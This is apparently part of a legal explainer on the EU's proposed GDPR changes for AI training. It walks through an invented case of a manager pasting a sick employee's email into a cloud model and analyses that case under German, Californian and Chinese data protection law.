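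The Council kept the exception but limited it to "incidental and residual" processing. As Barczentewicz describes the May 2026 version, a company had to:

- take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data
- erase any that it found
- protect the data from further use or disclosure if erasing it was impossible or clearly disproportionate, for example because a model had memorised it
- document what it did

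The May version also expressly excluded data that users enter in prompts while a system is in use. The exception would therefore cover a diagnosis that a company finds on a web page it has copied, but not the sister's diagnosis in its chat logs. If the final law keeps this exclusion, a provider that wants to train on chats will still have to filter out mentions of illnesses or find another exception.

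The exclusion also leaves unclear whether a chatbot may process the sister's health data even to answer the question about her landlord. None of the existing exceptions clearly covers this. The Commission's exception applied to the "operation" of AI as well as its development, so a provider could at least have tried to rely on it.

### Eleven months in the Council

Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, removed most of these changes. In its first compromise, dated 20 February, it dropped the new definition and the Commission's power over pseudonymised data. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. In the second compromise, dated 15 April, Cyprus also rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

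The compromise of 21 May brought much of Article 88c back as a recital, a passage in a law's preamble that guides interpretation but isn't binding. *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) listed the recital among the compromise's main additions. Under the recital, AI processing "may be regarded as" serving a legitimate interest, but the compromise dropped the unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz complained that it had removed both the certainty the Commission had offered companies and the stronger right it had offered everyone else.

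Cyprus put a draft negotiating position to the member states' ambassadors in June. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) shows that governments had recently also been debating trade secrets, cookies and incident reporting. They reached no agreement before Ireland took over the Council presidency from Cyprus on 1 July.

Industry groups then lobbied for Article 88c. IVSZ's September letter, *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), argued that a recital doesn't give businesses enough certainty and that national authorities might interpret it differently. Ireland restored the article that autumn. Max Schrems of noyb warned that everything people had ever typed into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations", as The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reported.

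The ambassadors discussed the Irish text on 7 October without adopting it. They agreed on a revised version on 21 October, after Ireland strengthened the protection of trade secrets (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany's reported objections were more about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment than about AI training.

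### The Council's October position

The table compares the Commission's proposal, the Council's October position and the law that would apply if neither passes. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) is the main source for the Council's position.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 | Current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on what each holder can identify | Wording unchanged; a new Article 25a applies a similar idea to pseudonymised data | The GDPR's definition as interpreted in the SRB judgment |
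| Criteria for pseudonymised data | Set by the Commission | Explained by the EDPB | EDPB guidelines, still in draft |
| Legitimate interests for AI | Article 88c, with an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis, with the ordinary right to object | The general three-step test |
| Leftover sensitive data | New exception | Narrower exception | No specific exception |
| Reporting breaches to the authority | If a high risk is likely, within 96 hours | The same | Unless a risk is unlikely, within 72 hours |

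Article 25a follows the SRB judgment more closely than the Commission's proposal did. Pseudonymised data isn't personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone, but the GDPR applies again if that party passes the data to someone who can. A processor is always subject to the GDPR, which would put the EDPB's view of processors into law.

The Council restored the Commission's AI provision, which benefits companies, but not the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed for the people whose data is used. Article 88bis instead refers to the existing right to object in Article 21, which requires people to give reasons. Cornelißen reads this as applying the right to AI processing on any legal basis. That would extend it slightly, since it currently covers only processing based on legitimate interests or public tasks.

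noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the vote, calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues that AI processing would automatically become lawful, even for decades-old chats and for people who were never an AI company's customers. It adds that the safeguards in Article 88bis already apply to all processing.

The group is largely right about the safeguards, but "automatically" is an overstatement. Cornelißen and Rudl both report that the legal basis remains Article 6, which includes the balancing test. A regulator could still decide that users' interest in keeping their conversations private outweighs a company's interest in training on them. The GDPR's limits on reusing data for a new purpose would also remain, although companies would surely cite Article 88bis to argue that training is compatible with the original purpose. Article 88bis would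 make these cases harder for regulators to win, particularly against providers that filter their chats and offer an opt-out.

The proposal would require companies to report a data breach to authorities only if it is likely to create a high risk for the people affected. Under this threshold, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't need to report the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, because leaked conversation titles and partial card details didn't create a high risk. The EDPB and the EDPS support the higher threshold, which would spare authorities many trivial reports. But a company that underestimates the risk may never report the leak, and outsiders would find it hard to notice the mistake.

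### Parliament's turn

Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party leads the work in the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats leads it in the civil liberties committee. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The campaign group noyb rated 248 of the European People's Party's amendments as weakening privacy, Rijo reports. The political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

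Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. Parliament can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that, with the Commission taking part. In March 2026, the EU's heads of government asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, which is no longer possible. Lithuania will have taken over the Council's presidency from Ireland by the time the talks start.

Parliament's position is hard to predict. In June the civil liberties group Liberties said that the Council was defending the GDPR's core protections, while Parliament might be more willing to reduce them. The Council has since moved closer to the Commission's position on AI training, so if Parliament also favours AI companies, Article 88bis will probably survive in some form.

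### The law without the amendments

If the amendments fail, providers will keep working under the present GDPR, and some lawyers think they would lose little. The Court of Justice first considered what a particular holder of data can find out in its 2016 *Breyer* judgment. The case concerned a website operator that stored visitors' internet addresses. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had legal means of getting the visitors identified through their internet providers. The SRB judgment developed this approach. In written comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), France welcomed keeping the current definition of personal data as the Court now interprets it.

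Companies can already argue that legitimate interests cover AI training. The EDPB accepted this in principle in Opinion 28/2024, and a Cologne court accepted it for Meta's training on public posts. Barczentewicz concedes that the authorities' attitude may matter more than whether the rule is in an article or a recital.

However, the existing rulings and guidance leave more room for dispute than a statute would, and none of them settles whether a company may train on private chats. Companies can reasonably complain about having to spend millions on training without knowing whether a regulator will object.

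The amendments would matter most for sensitive data in material copied from the web. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping tolerate some of this data, but they are neither final nor binding, so a statutory exception would be much safer to rely on. Providers that train on chats would benefit far less, particularly if the final law excludes prompts from the exception.

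## An employer pastes a sick employee's email into a cloud model

At work, people often write prompts about colleagues, customers and staff who have no say in the matter. The following example is invented. Eva Brandt sends her manager, Martin, this email:

> The hospital confirmed on Monday that I have Crohn's disease. I start treatment this week and will be away for three weeks. Could Tom take over the Hartmann account? You can reach me on 0171 3920012. Eva Brandt

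Martin pastes the whole email into a cloud model and asks for a kind reply. Suppose the same thing happens in the company's Munich, Los Angeles and Shanghai offices. At first, Martin uses the company's business account.

### Whose consent counts

As usual with a business account, the employer is the controller under all three laws and the AI provider is its processor. Martin is neither, since he acts for the employer.

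Martin or his employer made a contract with the provider by accepting its terms, but only Eva can consent to the use of her data, and she doesn't know about the prompt. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), business customers promise that they have given all necessary notices and have all necessary "rights, consents and authorizations". This promise determines which company is to blame if any of these are missing, but it doesn't replace Eva's consent.

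### Munich

An employer that handles health data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an Article 9 exception, as the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023. The employment contract covers most of what Martin has to do, such as noting the absence and finding someone for the Hartmann account.

"Eva is off sick" is health data even without the diagnosis. This follows from *Lindqvist*, a 2003 case about a Swedish parish website, in which the Court held that a remark about a colleague's injured foot and medical leave was health data.

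Article 9(2)(b) allows an employer to process such data when necessary for its rights and duties under employment law, if EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises it and provides safeguards. In Germany, section 26(3) of the Federal Data Protection Act authorises this unless the employee's interests override the employer's. A 2023 Court of Justice judgment cast doubt on a more general paragraph of section 26, but lawyers mostly still treat paragraph 3 as valid.

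The exception covers recording Eva's sick leave. It is much harder to apply to her diagnosis, because German sick-pay law requires her to say that she can't work and for how long, but not why. The certificate her employer receives also omits the diagnosis. Eva chose to mention her diagnosis, so Martin did nothing wrong by reading it. But he didn't need it to write "get well soon, Tom will take over", so he had no good reason to pass it to another company.

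The employer could ask Eva for explicit consent instead, but the consent would be weak. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB considered it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer, and it regards consent as a problem for most processing at work. Under German law, an authority must also consider how dependent the employee is, and consent is more likely to be voluntary if she gains something or wants the same thing as the employer. Eva gains almost nothing if Martin uses a model to write three sentences. She has also just announced a three-week absence, which makes it a bad time to refuse her manager a favour. She could also withdraw her consent at any time.

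German employers usually need the works council's agreement as well, because a business account that records who asked what lets them monitor staff. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what staff did there. That gives employers an incentive to leave staff on private accounts, which are far worse for people like Eva.

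### Los Angeles

The CCPA largely exempted staff data until the end of 2022. Since then, employees have had the same rights as customers if their employer is big enough for the law to apply. The employer needs no legal basis, but its notice to staff must cover health information.

She would expect her manager to answer her email, so Martin's use of it passes the purpose test. Her right to limit the use of sensitive data doesn't help her either, because Martin isn't trying to infer anything about her. The remaining issue is proportionality, since Martin doesn't need the diagnosis to write the reply, whether he is in Los Angeles or Munich. A Californian regulator would be less likely than a German one to bring a case over it, though.

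California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act may be stricter. It requires employers to protect medical information they receive and generally to get the employee's written authorisation before disclosing it. The act covers information that comes from a doctor, hospital or insurer, so it would clearly cover a hospital letter attached to the email. Whether it covers Eva's own sentence about her diagnosis is arguable.

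CalPrivacy has enforced the CCPA's rules on staff data. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million. Among other things, the agency said the company hadn't told job applicants about their rights and had passed personal data to other companies without the contracts that the CCPA requires.

### Shanghai

Article 13 of China's PIPL lets an employer process data without consent where this is necessary for human-resources management under lawful labour rules and collective contracts. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), the general view is that an employer who can show this necessity doesn't need the employee's consent. Otherwise, the employer must get consent, including separate consent where the law requires it.

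Eva's illness is sensitive data under the PIPL. In answers published in January 2026, the CAC cites a national standard and lists disease conditions and past medical history as examples of such data (translated in Zhou, 2026, *China PIPL*). Article 28 permits handling sensitive data only for a specific purpose, with a real need and strict protection.

A Chinese employer may have more reason than a German one to know Eva's diagnosis, because the length of protected sick leave in China can depend on the illness. So the HR ground may well cover keeping the diagnosis in her personnel file. But the employer would again struggle to show that drafting a reply required giving the model the diagnosis.

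The employer must also assess the effects on staff in advance. It can presumably do this once for the whole tool, because assessing every email separately would be unworkable.

### Sending the email out of China

If the model runs on servers abroad, the employer is also exporting Eva's data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so the company in this example uses another foreign provider.

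Article 38 of the PIPL allows three main routes for sending personal data abroad: a security assessment by the CAC, certification by a specialised body, or a standard contract drafted by the CAC. The route depends on how many people's data the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. The table follows *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024), an English translation of the rules now in force.

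| Data sent abroad since 1 January | Route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data on fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None needed |
| Ordinary data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary data on 1 million people or more, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure need the assessment regardless of volume, unless another exemption applies. Any other company can send abroad the names and telephone numbers of 99,999 people without using any of these routes. But the exemption for small volumes excludes sensitive data, so Eva's diagnosis alone requires a standard contract or certification.

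Two exemptions might apply to the employer, and one depends on its location. A free trade zone can publish a list of the data that needs a route, and companies in the zone may export any other data without one. Shanghai has such a zone, so the address of the employer's office could matter.

The other is an exemption for exports of staff data that are "really necessary" for cross-border HR management under lawful labour rules and collective contracts. The law firm Seyfarth reads this as covering exports to a foreign parent company or an outside HR platform. The Chinese lawyers 黄 and 郭 (2024) include attendance among the usual HR purposes in *在华外企向境外提供 HR 数据的合规问题*, so a sick note is at least the kind of document the exemption could cover.

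Necessity is again the weak point. In October 2025 a company asked the CAC whether the exemption covers employees' identity documents and bank details. Zhou reports in *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer* that the regulator didn't approve any category of data as such. The employer has to show that it needs each item for HR management, and may send only those items. The CAC addressed necessity again in July 2026, this time for job applicants' CVs, according to the lawyer Barbara Li in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). A payroll system in Frankfurt needs a Shanghai employee's bank details, but Martin could write his reply himself or use a Chinese model, so it's hard to see why Eva's diagnosis has to leave the country.

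Even an exempt employer keeps its other duties. Article 10 of the export rules lists informing people, getting their consent and assessing the impact. Hao's English version says "individual consent", which is too weak. The Chinese text requires *separate* consent. Pißler (2024) prints it beside a German translation in *Bestimmungen zur Förderung und Normierung des grenzüberschreitenden Umlaufs von Daten*.

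An employer relying on the HR ground may still need separate consent. The CAC's October 2025 answers list it among the duties that survive an exemption, and Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025) takes the same view. The employer could argue otherwise, because Article 13 waives consent for the HR ground and the CAC's standard contract asks for separate consent where the export is based on consent. Under rules in force since January 2026, a company must give notice, get separate consent and assess the impact before it applies for certification, according to China Daily's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025).

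According to Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026), the CAC's answers of 24 July 2026 require a company asking for consent to tell people who the foreign recipient is, why it is sending the data, what kinds of data it is sending and how they can exercise their rights. A general clause in the staff handbook is therefore not enough. Since September 2026, companies that process fewer than 100,000 people's data can use simpler forms of notice and consent, which should help many foreign firms' Chinese offices.

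The employer should probably ask for the employee's consent. But if a manager must first email a sick employee about a foreign AI company, its purposes for processing her data and her rights, a cloud model is the wrong tool for writing her a get-well message.

### What the contract must contain

A provider counts as a processor only while it works within limits the employer sets, and all three laws require a contract setting those limits. Prighter's *Contract Requirements for Service Providers and Contractors* reproduces the California regulation. The last column shows OpenAI's addendum, in force since January 2026.

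| | GDPR, Article 28 | CCPA | PIPL, Article 21 | OpenAI's addendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Subject, duration, nature and purpose; types of data and people | Specific business purposes, not generic ones | Purpose, period, method and types of data | "The performance of the Services under the Agreement" |
| Limits | Only on documented instructions | No selling or sharing; no use outside the stated purposes, with some exceptions | Nothing beyond the agreement | Only on the customer's instructions, which include its settings |
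| Subcontractors | Controller authorises them; same duties apply | Notice and a written contract | Only with the controller's consent | General permission; 30 days to object to a new one |
| Checks | Information and audits | Reasonable steps to check and to stop misuse | Controller must supervise | One audit a year at the customer's expense; a summary of audit reports may replace it |
| End of contract | Delete or return | Help with deletion requests | Delete or return | Delete or return, unless the law requires storage |

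Article 28 also requires confidentiality, security, and help with breaches and with people's requests about their data. OpenAI promises all of these, so the addendum covers Article 28's list quite well for Munich. European customers sign with OpenAI's Irish company, which relies on standard contractual clauses or an adequacy decision if it sends data outside Europe.

Eva's diagnosis is sensitive data. In the schedule that describes the data, OpenAI states that no sensitive data is "intended to be transferred" unless a user includes it unexpectedly. That is reasonable for a marketing team, but an HR department that pastes in sick notes every week expects to include such data, so the schedule no longer describes what the employer is doing. The employer should have the schedule changed or keep sick notes out of its prompts.

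California's regulation also bars a contract from describing the purpose in generic terms, "such as referencing the entire contract generally". The description in OpenAI's schedule comes very close to that. OpenAI's main agreement or an order form may be more specific, and an employer in Los Angeles should check that one of them is.

American Legal Blogger's *The Paper Trail* (2026) points out that a business which signs a contract but never enforces it or uses its audit rights may lose its defence if the provider breaks the law. Few small employers will inspect OpenAI at their own expense, but asking for the audit summary once a year costs nothing.

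More questions remain unresolved under the PIPL. The addendum has no terms specific to China and doesn't include the CAC's standard contract, so a similar document from another foreign provider wouldn't be enough for Shanghai. According to the CAC's October 2025 answers, the standard contract must also name any overseas third parties that will receive the data. That requirement is hard to meet when the provider can change its list of subcontractors by publishing a blog post.

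### Retention and abuse monitoring

OpenAI's addendum sets no retention period and makes the customer responsible for choosing a lawful one. An employer that never sets one may therefore keep Eva's diagnosis in Martin's chat history long after it would have deleted the email.

Providers also keep some prompts to look for abuse. According to its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI normally kept these logs for up to 30 days on its API, and approved customers could have it store none. Anthropic normally deleted business customers' API prompts within 30 days, but it could keep flagged ones for years, as it can with consumer chats. Employers should check the current periods.

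An email about Crohn's disease is unlikely to set off a filter, but an email in which an employee says he has thought about killing himself might, and a stranger could then read it.

It isn't clear whether a provider that screens prompts for abuse is still a processor. It can argue that screening is part of running a secure service for the customer. But it also screens to protect itself and the public, and would do so even if the employer objected, which looks more like a purpose of its own. OpenAI's addendum doesn't mention abuse monitoring. In its business terms, which have long been more open about such processing, Microsoft accepts the duties of an independent controller for certain operations, such as fighting fraud and cybercrime.

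The type of account can affect whether the provider keeps deleted chats. When a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve them in 2025, the company said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers whose prompts it didn't store.

### When the provider trains on the email

Suppose the provider now uses Martin's prompts to train a model for all its customers.

In Munich, Article 28(10) of the GDPR makes the model provider a controller for the training, even if the contract describes it as a processor. If the employer agreed to the training, for example by switching on a data-sharing option, it has disclosed Eva's health data to another controller and needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for the disclosure. The employment exception can't cover this, because an employer doesn't need to improve someone else's model to manage sick leave.

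The PIPL leads to much the same place, and the employer would need Eva's separate consent to pass her data on.

California's regulations are more permissive, letting a service provider use a client's data internally to build or improve the service it provides to that client. In one example, an email marketing company may study how people respond to a client's messages and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use the client's address list to send another client's emails. Training a model on business prompts seems closer to the permitted use, unless the model later repeats Eva's email to somebody else. A provider that trains on prompts might therefore remain a service provider under California law while becoming a controller under the GDPR.

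OpenAI's addendum is stricter than the Californian rule because OpenAI agrees to process customers' data only to deliver the service, a limit the employer can enforce.

### The manager's private account

Now suppose Martin pastes Eva's email into the chatbot he uses at home, because the company has no business account or has one he finds slow.

His purpose is still to answer a work email, so his employer generally remains responsible for the disclosure. The exemptions for household and personal affairs don't apply. If he had pasted the email to satisfy his own curiosity about Crohn's disease, he would probably have become a controller himself. In either case, an employer that banned private accounts would have a better defence, but it would need to show that it trained staff and gave them an alternative. In May 2024 Germany's data protection authorities advised employers to provide work accounts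 for this purpose.

The provider's role changes because it has no contract with the employer. Its consumer terms let it decide how long to keep the email and whether to train on it, and many providers train by default. Martin can turn training off, but that does not replace a contract.

- In Munich, the employer has given health data to an independent controller without an Article 9 exception. This is unlawful on almost any reading, even if nobody ever looks at the email again.
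- In Los Angeles, the provider isn't a service provider, because it has no contract that meets the regulations. Prighter's *Service Providers and Contractors* reproduces this rule. The employer therefore loses the exemption for service providers in the CPPA (2026) regulations. It may even have "sold" Eva's diagnosis, if free use of a chatbot that learns from what people type counts as something valuable in return.
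- In Shanghai, the employer needs separate consent to give the data to another controller, on top of the export rules. It has almost certainly not asked. The PIPL also allows fines on the people directly responsible, which could include Martin.

Eva is in the worst position. If she asks her employer to delete the email everywhere, the employer can delete it from its own systems and instruct a processor to do the same, but it can't open Martin's private account and may not know the account exists.

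### A redacted prompt

Martin could have typed this instead:

> An employee will be away for three weeks and asks whether a colleague can take over a client account. Write a kind reply that agrees and doesn't ask about the reason.

He then adds the names himself. The answer will be just as good, because it doesn't depend on who Eva is or what illness she has.

| | What becomes lighter | What remains |
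|---|---|---|
| Munich | No health data in the prompt, so no Article 9 exception for it; a leak would be far less serious | The contract under Article 28; a legal basis for the data about Martin and, as far as the employer is concerned, Eva |
| Los Angeles | No name or medical information for thieves to steal, so hardly any risk of statutory damages over Eva | The service-provider contract and notice to staff, since the account records Martin's use |
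| Shanghai | No sensitive data, so the exemption for fewer than 100,000 people can apply to the export | Notice and, on the cautious reading, separate consent for any personal data that still leaves China |

The prompt may not be anonymous for the employer, which still has Eva's email and can see when Martin wrote his prompt. Under the PIPL, it is probably de-identified at best. If the EDPB is right about processors, a prompt that is personal data for the employer is also personal data for the provider. This is one reason the employer still needs a good contract, although redaction makes it less critical.

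Redaction helps most with the private account, where there is no contract. The provider receives a sentence that could describe thousands of people, so training on it would do little harm. Martin shouldn't rely on software that removes only names, because it would leave the diagnosis and the Hartmann account in the text.

Some questions do depend on the illness. If Eva returns and asks for changes to her working day, a model can't suggest much without knowing what she needs. Martin can describe the need without naming the disease. For example, he could write that an employee who has to take frequent breaks at short notice would like a desk near the toilets and fewer long meetings. This description is still health data if anyone can connect it to Eva, so he should use the business account.
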